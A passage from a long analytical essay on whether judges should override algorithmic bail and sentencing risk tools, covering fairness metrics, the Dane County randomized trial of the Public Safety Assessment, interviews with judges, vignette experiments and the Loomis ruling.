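Suppose the tool recommends jail for everyone rated high. A judge could give people who would not reoffend the same chance of jail in both groups by releasing about 57 of the 75 high scorers in group A and none of the 25 in group B. But she would have to treat people with the same 60% risk differently depending on their group. The other error rate would still be unequal, because about 78% of the people in group A who reoffend would go free, compared with 50% in group B.

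The same conflict affects tests of judges. The outcome test checks whether a judge applies the same standard of risk to defendants of different races, while the New York measure checks whether equally safe defendants of different races have the same chance of release. When Arnold and colleagues simulated racial release quotas that virtually eliminated the disparity between equally safe defendants, a gap of 1.3 to 3.9 points remained at the margin.

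### Whether overrides reduce a tool's bias

To show that overrides reduce a tool's bias, a researcher would have to apply one of these measures to both the tool's recommendations and the judges' decisions for the same defendants. Suppose a tool recommends release for 90% of white defendants and 80% of Black defendants who would behave well. Overrides narrow the gap from 10 points to 4 if judges release 88% and 84% of these defendants, but widen it to 15 if judges release 85% and 70%.

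The comparison should also account for how many people the judge and the algorithm would each release, since a judge who releases everyone has no racial gap but has not corrected any particular score. Ideally, it would use only measures of misconduct that do not depend on police decisions.

Researchers have seldom made this comparison. The Miami, Philadelphia and New York outcome studies do not separate overrides from decisions that followed a tool's advice. Goh and colleagues compared New York judges' decisions with their tool's recommendations, but did not compare how Black and white defendants behaved after release. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions of any kind.

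Angelova and colleagues came closest to determining whether racial disparity comes from the judge or the algorithm. They found that for about two-thirds of judges, the racial gap among equally risky defendants was larger than the algorithm would have produced. This suggests that departing from the algorithm's advice usually made racial disparity worse in that court.

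## The randomized trial of a bail algorithm in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, makes it possible to compare judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's advice. Angelova and colleagues could not make that comparison, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied saw an algorithm's advice in every case. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Dane County court showed its bail judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of cases, chosen essentially at random. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county.

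### How the trial worked

A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge and both lawyers a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation from the county's policy table, and the defendant's age and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, counting only each person's first case, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020; final version 2023). The judge had the printout in 948 of them.

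In Dane County, a court commissioner acts as the judge at this stage. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of cases, according to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). With or without the printout, he had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The prosecutor usually spoke about the charges and criminal record, and the public defender could tell him about the defendant's job, family and time in the county. He could also look up state court records during the hearing, which typically lasted three to seven minutes. The mid-Atlantic judges had much less information, and usually decided from a written report before the hearing.

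The commissioner mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing unless they break it. The county rarely collected even then, so this was effectively release on recognizance. Cash bail requires a deposit with the court, and Wisconsin has no bail bondsmen to lend the money. State law allowed detention without bail, but the procedure was so burdensome that the researchers found no attempt to use it. A commissioner who wanted to hold someone therefore set a high cash bail.

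Imai and colleagues divided cash bail into small amounts (up to $1,000) and large ones. About 75% of defendants received a signature bond, 14% small cash bail and 12% large cash bail.

### How the printout changed decisions

Staff also calculated the PSA in odd-numbered cases but did not show it to the commissioner. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could therefore count how often his decisions differed from recommendations he had not seen.

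| Tool's recommendation and commissioner's decision | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Only the right-hand column contains overrides. Lenient overrides outnumbered harsh ones by more than two to one, the reverse of the pattern in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city. One reason is that the tool recommended cash bail in 35% of these cases, so the commissioner had many chances to be lenient.

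The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases when he could not see its advice and in about 24% when he could, so most of his overrides probably reflect how he already decided cases. Goh and colleagues could not settle this point in New York.

The printout did have some influence. When the tool recommended cash bail, 57% of defendants received a signature bond anyway without the printout, and 48% did with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, 15% received cash bail without the printout, and 11% did with it. These changes cancelled out, and 705 people in each group received signature bonds.

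Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when the commissioner had the printout. The printout may have reduced noise, or it may have led him to pay less attention to relevant differences between defendants.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final results from all 30 months of the trial. The printout again moved decisions modestly towards the tool's advice. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second-highest, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not.

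Yet the printout had no statistically significant effect on missed court dates, new crime, days in jail or racial fairness. For example, 28% of cases had a new offence with the printout and 27% without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find, across the wider literature, that tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

Hanson had expected the printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to have a larger effect. In December 2019 he told the researchers that he would be "astonished" if it made no difference to outcomes, and he called the PSA the best tool he had.

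### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

The average effect could be zero even if the algorithm improved decisions for some defendants and worsened them for others. Imai and colleagues therefore classified defendants by what they would do under each decision. Safe defendants would not commit misconduct under either a signature bond or cash bail. Preventable cases are defendants who would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not under cash bail, and risky defendants would commit it either way. A useful tool should lead to more cash bail in preventable cases and less for safe defendants. Whether risky defendants should face cash bail depends on how one weighs the downsides of jail.

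For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67% of defendants were safe and 20% were risky. Small cash bail would have prevented a missed date in 6% of cases, and only large cash bail would have done so in another 7%.

Nobody can observe how the same person would behave under two different decisions, so these are estimates for groups with similar records. They assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's behaviour, which is doubtful because the commissioner also heard about jobs and families. The researchers tested how much such unrecorded information might matter and got largely similar results, though the estimates for women became much less certain. The estimates also require assuming that harsher bail never causes misconduct, which would be wrong if someone stole to raise the money.

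The printout had little overall effect on decisions in any of these groups, but it may have affected women and men differently. Among women, 79% received signature bonds without the printout and 84% with it. Among men, the shares were 74% and 72%. The increase appeared among both safe and risky women, so the printout did not seem to help the commissioner tell them apart. It may have led to harsher decisions for men at higher risk of violence, as its designers intended. But only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, and Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

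The trial found no clear effect on racial disparity, which it could test only among men. Without the algorithm's printout, 76% of white men and 71% of non-white men received signature bonds. With it, the figures were 73% and 70%.

### Judge alone, judge with algorithm, algorithm alone

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the printout reduced errors. They counted a signature bond followed by misconduct as one kind of error and needless cash bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, as the other. The court's records show how often the first kind happened but, because of the selective labels problem, not how often the second did.

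Randomization lets researchers measure how the printout changes the number of people needlessly given cash bail, even though they can't measure the number itself. In an invented example, the commissioner sees 100 people without the printout and gives 75 of them signature bonds, and 57 of the 75 behave well. He sees another 100 with the printout and again gives 75 signature bonds, but this time 59 behave well. Because chance formed the groups, about the same number in each would behave well if everyone received a signature bond. If that number is 70, needless cash bail falls from 13 people to 11. If it is 80, needless cash bail falls from 23 people to 21, which is also a drop of two.

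In the real data, the printout did not detectably change either kind of error, overall or within any racial group or sex. It also did not make the commissioner noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the choice of bond, which may not be quite true. Greiner and colleagues report that when the commissioner referred a defendant for supervision, staff usually took the level from the policy table if the case had a printout, and otherwise used their own judgement. If closer supervision prevents misconduct, some of the printout's effect on behaviour came from supervision rather than the choice of bond.

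No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the algorithm alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would compare with the commissioner. Without the algorithm's printout, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm would have chosen cash bail, and the records show how they behaved. If, for example, 140 of them behaved well, the algorithm would have set needless cash bail for those 140. But it would also have released the 89 people for whom only the commissioner chose cash bail. If all 89 would have behaved well, the algorithm would have set needless cash bail for 51 more people than the commissioner did, and if none would have, for 140 more. The algorithm does worse on this measure in either case. Its total number of errors is less certain, and in this example could be anywhere from 4 fewer than the commissioner's to 174 more.

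Used alone, the tool would have set needless cash bail significantly more often than the commissioner did, whether or not the commissioner saw its printout. The excess was especially large for non-white defendants. The tool would also have made more errors in total, most clearly when the researchers counted only violent crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, to decide the same cases from the facts the PSA uses. Llama 3 also set needless cash bail more often than the commissioner did. Far more capable models now exist, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could do today.

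### Why the algorithm did worse here

These findings seem to contradict the studies in which algorithms outperformed judges, but the comparisons differ in several ways.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | Mostly one commissioner |
| Tool advised severity in | 16% of cases (detention) | 36% of cases (cash bail) |
| Algorithm's cut-off in the comparison | Matched to each judge's release rate | Set by the county's policy table |
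| Treatment of people who paid cash bail | Counted as released | Counted as given cash bail |
| Measure of performance | Misconduct among people released | Misconduct after a signature bond, plus needless cash bail |

The cut-off for cash bail probably matters most. Without the printout, the commissioner set cash bail in 25% of cases, while the tool would have set it in 36%. Suppose only 10 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond. A tool that ranked everyone perfectly but set cash bail for the riskiest 36 would do so needlessly for 26, while a judge who chose 25 people at random would do so needlessly for only 22 or 23. The commissioner may therefore have been less needlessly harsh than the tool without being any better at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues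 did in New York.

The measure of error also favours leniency. Police rearrested only about 5% of defendants for violence, so almost everyone given cash bail would probably not have been violent without it. If both kinds of error count equally, a court that gave everyone a signature bond would almost certainly have made fewer errors on violent crime than either the commissioner or the tool.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied the weights. For missed court dates, the commissioner did better than the tool if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, he did better if it was at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Below those ratios, the data could not show which was better, so the study does not settle the question for someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless cash bail. But the data did not favour the tool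 at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The PSA may also have predicted missed court dates poorly in this county. Danser and colleagues found that people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The difference was much larger in the New Mexico courts that Severson and colleagues studied. The researchers do not regard the Dane County pattern as conclusive, and closer supervision of high scorers could have narrowed the difference there.

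The number of judges also matters. About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and the commissioner who handled most of the trial's cases may have been like them.

### What explains the commissioner's leniency

The trial shows that the commissioner accepted more risk than the county's policy table did. This seems to have been partly deliberate. Hanson told the researchers that he looked mainly at the failure-to-appear score and its inputs, and paid less attention to the recommendation. He doubted that the policy table rested on evidence and suspected it came from a debate about community standards, so he was disagreeing with the policy more than with the prediction.

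The commissioner may also have had better information than the tool. If so, the people he spared cash bail should have been safer to release than others with the same scores. Angelova and colleagues could test this because they had enough strict and lenient judges to compare, but Dane County had too few commissioners. Researchers could still raise the tool's cut-off until it recommended cash bail as rarely as the commissioner imposed it, and then compare their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows this, but their main comparison uses the county's own cut-off.

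The trial cannot identify mercy, because it randomized whether the commissioner received the algorithm's printout, not the defendants' circumstances, and the data do not include the jobs and families that the commissioner heard about. Under Wisconsin law, cash bail should also be no higher than is needed to make the defendant return, so a commissioner who gave a signature bond to someone likely to return anyway was applying the law correctly.

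The judge was harsher towards high scorers when he had the tool's printout. A score based mostly on the criminal record should not have changed decisions that rested on a firm principle or on something he learned at the hearing, so at least some of the signature bonds he gave high scorers without the printout probably had a weaker basis. A new fact in the printout, such as a pending case the prosecutor had missed, may explain some of the changes.

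His leniency may have caused little additional misconduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that the choice of bail affected misconduct for only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, many lenient overrides spared people a payment or time in jail without causing any additional misconduct, and a better risk score could not have prevented much misconduct because bail prevented so little. Danser and colleagues describe this explanation, like the PSA's weak predictions, as a best guess.

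The 5% estimate also shows a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct on a signature bond, even if that person would do the same after paying. They acknowledge that a full measure would include behaviour under both decisions, but it would need stronger assumptions.

### Statistical power and the limits of one county

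With about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error on a difference in new crime is roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points. For total errors, it is roughly 5 to 7 points before any statistical adjustment. The printout raised agreement with the tool by less than 6 points. If it changed only that many decisions, and every change corrected a mistake, the improvement might still have been too small to detect. The full trial had about two and a half times as many cases, so its finding of no effect on outcomes is stronger evidence.

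The two early analyses also used different versions of the data. Imai and colleagues recorded a missed court date in 29% of cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues in 18%, so their results for that outcome are not directly comparable.

The printout may also have made less difference over time. Hanson said that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he used those guesses, the trial would understate the tool's effect on a judge who had never seen it.

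Dane County was an atypical place to test a bail algorithm. Both sides had lawyers at nearly every hearing, and most defendants were receiving signature bonds before the experiment began. The county also gave many people accused of minor offences citations instead of arresting them, which probably left the court with a larger share of serious cases. An algorithm might make more difference where judges know less about defendants or set cash bail more often.

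In January 2020, two years before the last follow-up period was due to end, the county began providing the printout in all eligible jail cases, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The Access to Justice Lab also arranged a randomized evaluation in Polk and Linn counties in Iowa. In January 2024 it was still pursuing trials outside Wisconsin and planned to report their combined results, which could show whether the PSA predicts better elsewhere and whether bail changes more people's behaviour.

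## What interviews, observation and hypothetical cases show about judges' reasons

Jason Hanson, who heard most of the cases in the Dane County trial, told researchers why he gave the tool's recommendations little weight. Few judges leave such an explanation, so most of the researchers discussed so far had to infer judges' reasons from court records of who was jailed and released. Other researchers have interviewed judges, watched them at work, or given them hypothetical cases that differ in one detail.

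### Judges who did not read the advice

Some judges don't know that a tool is advising them, so an override isn't always a disagreement. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. The tool gives each offender 0 to 18 points for facts such as age, sex and criminal record, but judges never see the score. The sentencing form shows only "Additional Information" for anyone at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is advice to order a background report, which the state's Sentencing Commission hoped would help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

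Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the advice appeared on the form. One could not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The Commission's own figures show that judges ordered reports about as often after the tool was introduced as before, which supports these accounts.

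Judges most often ignored the tool because they found it useless. They had settled habits about when to order a report, and in the two largest counties the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report can take 60 days or more, and one judge refused on principle to leave someone in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's advice. About half the judges also worried that using a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, but this was usually a secondary reason.

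Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% agreed to talk. She thinks they probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues, so neglect of it was probably even more widespread. She discloses that she campaigns against such technology. Her findings may not apply to bail tools like the PSA, because Pennsylvania's tool advises judges to order a report and does not recommend a sentence. But they show that an apparent override can come from a judge who never looked at the advice, a possibility Goh and colleagues could not rule out in New York.

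### Overrides for want of treatment

Virginia's judges know their sentencing tool better. For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of the state's Circuit Court judges in winter 2017–18, and 85 replied. Eight in ten said that the risk of another crime should count when they sentence drug and property offenders. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. Yet in the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave an alternative sentence to only 42% of the people for whom the tool recommended one. Individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%.

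Many judges said they had nowhere to send people. Seven in ten rated local alternatives, such as outpatient drug programmes, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said they would sentence differently if there were more. One described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview.

This explanation is convenient for judges because it blames whoever sets the budget. But Garrett and Monahan checked it against court data and found that judges imposed more non-jail sentences in districts with more treatment available. Districts differ in other ways too, so the correlation isn't proof, but few of the other reasons judges give have been checked even this much. If the explanation is right, some of the harsh overrides that Stevenson and Doleac counted in Virginia were neither biased nor arbitrary, because the judge thought the offender needed treatment and had none to offer.

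A minority of judges rejected the tool outright. One judge said they paid it very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Limited training may be part of the problem, since new judges received only two slides about the tool. No survey question was about age, so the answers cannot show whether judges would cite youth as their reason for the leniency that Stevenson and Doleac measured.

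### Citing the score when it helps

Bail judges work under more pressure. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban counties. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties, in the Midwest.

The judges described three kinds of pressure. They had a few minutes for each case and sometimes received the file just as the clerk called the case. The law required them to protect the public and also to impose the least restrictive conditions that would work. They also feared news coverage of their decisions, and judges in the Southern county had a name for their wish to stay out of the next day's local paper.

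Under these pressures, judges cited the risk score when it supported what they wanted to do and set it aside when it did not. Judges opened most of the hearings Esthappan watched by saying that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When they then went against a score, they said they were doing so "despite the" score and added a brief moral comment on the case. Esthappan concludes that scores helped judges justify punitive decisions, and so expanded the discretion that policymakers had hoped to restrain.

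The interviews support the claim about selective use better than the claim about punitiveness. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall said he sometimes cited a score to justify setting bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Another, called Garcia, described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Both were being lenient, but Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure effects on release, so it cannot show whether judges more often used scores to excuse severity or leniency.

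Garcia also said that the scores overlooked guns with extended magazines, which she considered exceptionally dangerous. Several months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score. She ordered the man detained because he had used such a weapon. Researchers rarely see a judge state a reason and later act on it. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that she held to her reason over time.

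Other judges share her view of guns. *Judging Risk* cites a review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, reported by a journalist in 2016, in which judges set bail for 98% of people charged with gun possession. The tool recommended bail in about 5% of those cases. Noise can't explain decisions this uniform. Judges may be making the mistake Sunstein calls current offense bias, or they may be right that a gun charge indicates a danger the tool misses. Neither Esthappan's interviews nor the Chicago figures can show which explanation is correct.

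Other officials exercise some discretion before the judge sees a score. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people, mostly staff of the agencies that calculate bail scores, and visited eight jurisdictions. Many admitted to adjusting the facts used to calculate a score or the recommendation based on it. One Virginia officer, who had to record whether defendants worked at least 20 hours a week, said he didn't care whether they declared the income. His reading of the rule would favour people paid in cash. Officers also suspected jail staff of reporting that defendants had declined an interview to avoid arranging one. A judge might then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative. A judge who appears to follow the tool may therefore be following an officer's sympathies or suspicions.

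### How far to trust judges' own accounts

People's explanations of their decisions often don't match how they made them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which bail judges said they considered many factors, including employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple rule using only two facts best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. The judges may still have been sincere, since a judge can consider a defendant's job in every case and rarely let it change the result.

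Pruss's interviews show signs of the same problem. Seven of her 15 judges thought they sentenced better than other judges. Nine remarked that judges dislike being told what to do, but did not think this applied to them. Judges may also overstate how far they follow a tool. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% said they always or often followed its recommendations, whereas the Chicago review found that judges went against the tool in 85% of cases. The two figures come from different courts, so the gap is only suggestive. What the mid-Atlantic bail judges told Angelova and colleagues about their priorities may also be inaccurate.

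### The same offence, a richer or poorer defendant

Researchers can change one fact in a hypothetical case and see whether the decision changes, without relying on judges' accounts of themselves. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, randomly gave 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a drug case. The offender was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school in two versions, and a computer technician with a degree in the other two. One version of each included risk assessment information, and everything else was the same.

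Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarizes the article, with long extracts, and gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison over probation.

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer offender | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Richer offender | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

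Judges were about 14 points more lenient towards the poorer man without the risk information, and about 17 points harsher towards him with it. Only about 85 judges read each version, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The evidence for the reversal, a swing of about 30 points, is stronger than the evidence for either gap alone.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan explain the reversal by noting that a sentencing judge has to weigh both blame and the risk of reoffending. Poverty can make an offender seem less to blame, because hardship helps to explain the crime, but it can also make him seem more likely to offend again. Seeing a risk assessment may lead a judge to think more about that risk.

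To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a judge's severity is a weighted average of blame and risk, and that she thinks poverty lowers blame by 2 points and raises risk by 3. If she gives blame 70% of the weight, poverty makes her sentence half a point milder (0.7 × −2 + 0.3 × 3 = −0.5). Now suppose the printed assessment gives her no new information about the offender and doesn't change her beliefs about poor people, but leads her to give risk 60% of the weight. Poverty then makes her sentence one point harsher (0.4 × −2 + 0.6 × 3 = 1).

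The researchers also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same risk score as more alarming when the offender was poor. The experiment cannot distinguish such a mistake about risk from a decision to give risk more weight, which is a choice about what sentencing is for.

Tasioulas counts hardship among the grounds for mercy, so judges who saw no risk information may have been showing mercy when they treated the poorer man leniently. If so, the risk information was enough to reverse that mercy, even though it had no bearing on his blame. But each judge read only one version of the case, so the study doesn't show any individual judge changing her mind.

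The effect is probably weaker in real courts. The researchers deliberately wrote a borderline case, in which probation and prison were both plausible, and they expect judges to respond less to any one detail when they have a full file and a defendant in front of them. These decisions also sent no one to prison, and no newspaper would report a mistake, so a judge who was lenient in the study might be more cautious in court.

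### Lay people and risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people respond to scores when the defendants differ by race. They recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them for accurate predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these participants were more accurate than those who didn't see it, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. Their departures from its advice therefore made their predictions worse on average.

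Participants who saw the algorithm's predictions were less likely to wrongly predict misconduct by either Black or white defendants, but among high-risk defendants the advice affected the two groups differently. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), a study of how showing a defendant's race affects predictions, describes the result as a greater tendency to predict high risk for Black defendants when a tool was assisting. It contrasts this with Dressel and Farid's experiment, which found that race did not influence people's predictions. Both findings can be right, because Dressel and Farid's participants had no help from a tool and were told after each answer whether they had been correct.

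Participants' priorities may have changed as well. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on this joint work, reports that people who saw scores became more risk-averse. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if scores make officials neglect their other goals. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan give a similar explanation for the judges in their study.

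Members of the public have no legal training and haven't watched hundreds of defendants return to court or fail to, so their answers are weak evidence of how large the effect is among judges. They are a better sign that people can respond unevenly to scores even without a heavy caseload or an approaching election.

### Sympathy on appeal

One experiment with real judges varied sympathy for the defendant, though it did not concern bail or risk scores. Thirty-one US federal judges decided a hypothetical appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions and precedent did not. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, later gave the same materials to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions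 and sympathy did not, and students had responded in much the same way.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture by Posner, describes the judges as influenced "at the margins" by the defendant's good or bad attributes. Only about eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions.

The result makes it more plausible that sympathy also affects bail decisions, but it doesn't show that such sympathy is mercy. An appeal court has to decide whether the lower court got the law right, and a defendant's sympathetic qualities have little to do with that. They would be more relevant at sentencing than at bail. The much stronger models of 2026 might respond to the same file differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but that would not change what the experiment found about the judges.

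Hypothetical cases can also measure noise, since every judge reads the same file. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) gave two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The judges' sentences varied significantly more than the models' did. Some of that variation may reflect sincere disagreement about punishment, and a model's sentences can be consistent but wrong.

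### What written reasons would add

If a judge wrote down her reason for each override, researchers could test those reasons. For example, they could check whether defendants released because a relative would drive them to court return for their hearings more often than others with the same score. If she wrote that a defendant cared for small children, they could check whether she treated other carers the same way.

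The second check requires more than the judge's reasons. If, as in the earlier invented example, she released white carers twice as often as equally risky Black carers, every release file would give the same respectable reason. Readers could detect the bias only if the court had also recorded which of the people she jailed were carers. Courts would therefore have to record facts such as family duties for every defendant, including those for whom the judge follows the recommendation.

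Judges would also have to give specific reasons, rather than just "flight risk", which Kentucky accepted. A box for "other information" would be no better unless judges had to say what the information was.

Six in ten Virginia judges thought that having to give a written reason for refusing an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender would lead to more such sentences. Two-thirds opposed the requirement, and their comments suggest that the main reason was paperwork. One judge estimated that each explanation would take 3 to 10 minutes. Judges refused an alternative to 1,963 low-risk offenders in the 2016 fiscal year, so explaining every refusal would have taken about 100 to 330 hours statewide, or roughly 40 minutes to two hours per judge. That seems like little extra work at sentencing, but bail courts handle far more cases. A federal appeals court declined to make Harris County, Texas,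 write 50,000 opinions a year explaining why defendants stayed in jail. A short form that required one specific fact would be more realistic in bail courts.

A written reason can be a rationalisation, and requiring one may lead officials to exercise discretion in less visible ways. Virginia requires pretrial officers to justify in writing any formal override of the bail tool's recommendation. Riley found that officers could avoid this requirement by adjusting the facts that went into the score, which left no written reason.

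## Whether judges should keep the power to override

About nine in ten of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study chose less accurately than the algorithm they overrode, and in several courts the overrides were harder on Black defendants. Yet Virginia's judges made some allowance for defendants' youth, which their tool did not. People who accept this evidence can still disagree about whether judges should keep the power to override, because some care most that a decision fits the person and others that similar people are treated alike. The choice also depends on what would replace the judge's discretion.

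### What a general rule misses

Hessick (2026), in *Equality and Justice*, defends discretion at sentencing by comparing two ways to write a traffic law. A state can set a limit of 65 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving unreasonably fast for the traffic and weather. The limit is clear and leaves less room for prejudice, but it will punish some safe drivers and miss some dangerous ones. The vaguer standard can fit each case, but drivers get less warning and biased officers get more freedom.

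Legal theorists generally prefer standards to rules when the relevant facts vary widely from case to case, as they do in negligence claims, and Hessick argues that sentencing is like this. Even Stephen Breyer, the main author of the detailed federal sentencing guidelines, wrote that "the number of possible relevant distinctions is endless". Bierschbach and Bibas similarly complain in *What's Wrong with Sentencing Equality?* that mandatory rules group offenders mostly by charge and criminal record, and then treat everyone in a group alike.

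The argument is weaker at bail, where the law makes far fewer facts relevant, but a tool can still miss some of them. The PSA would give Dana, the invented shoplifter, the same points whether she missed court because she forgot or because she was in hospital.

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow thinks suspicion of mercy has gone too far in American law. In *The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy* (2008), she traces this suspicion partly to the growth of government agencies. Lawyers learned to control agencies by making officials' decisions reviewable, and came to see any unreviewable decision about an individual as lawless. Pardons fit this view badly, and so does jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone despite strong evidence of guilt. According to *The Death of Mercy*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of her article, President Nixon granted 36% of the clemency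 petitions he received, while the first President Bush granted 5% and President Clinton 6%.

Barkow argues that unreviewable leniency should still have a place, because nobody can anticipate every human circumstance. Her examples are pardons and juries, so her argument does not automatically cover judges, whose decisions a higher court can often review. But if pardons have become rare, judges are among the few officials left who can soften a rule that fits someone badly. Prosecutors can also do this by declining to bring charges, and they don't have to give a reason.

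Another argument for discretion is that someone should be accountable for jailing a person. A defendant can appeal a judge's decision, and in many places voters can remove the judge. Simmons asks in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System* whether the public would accept algorithms making decisions that people have made for centuries.

But accountability to voters can make judges harsher, as it did with the bail judges facing re-election. Appeal courts are probably a better check, because they can also hear from the person in jail.

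### The Loomis ruling

Wisconsin's highest court has tried to let judges use risk scores while still making the decision themselves. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk COMPAS scores on all three of the tool's scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

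The trial judge cited the scores anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because he could not check how the company calculated them, they described groups and not him personally, and they took his sex into account.

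In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe, and what conditions to impose. The judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or the length of the sentence, or as the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

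The justices reasoned that sentencing has purposes a risk score does not measure, such as retribution, and they expected judges to use discretion when weighing the score in each case. They cited state guidance predicting that corrections staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances it does not account for. Judges often depart from their tools far more than this, although the comparison is rough because corrections staff do a different job. Virginia's judges, for example, rejected more than half of their tool's diversion recommendations.

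The limits are hard to apply because, if a low score can help keep one person out of prison, another person can end up there for lack of that help. Slobogin, who wrote with Stevenson about youth and risk scores, told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would make an offender much less likely to avoid prison. Urban Milwaukee republished the ProPublica report as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*.

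The duty to explain can also be too easy to satisfy. The trial judge said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, but neither he nor anyone else could check whether the scores had affected the sentence.

### Mercy as unequal treatment

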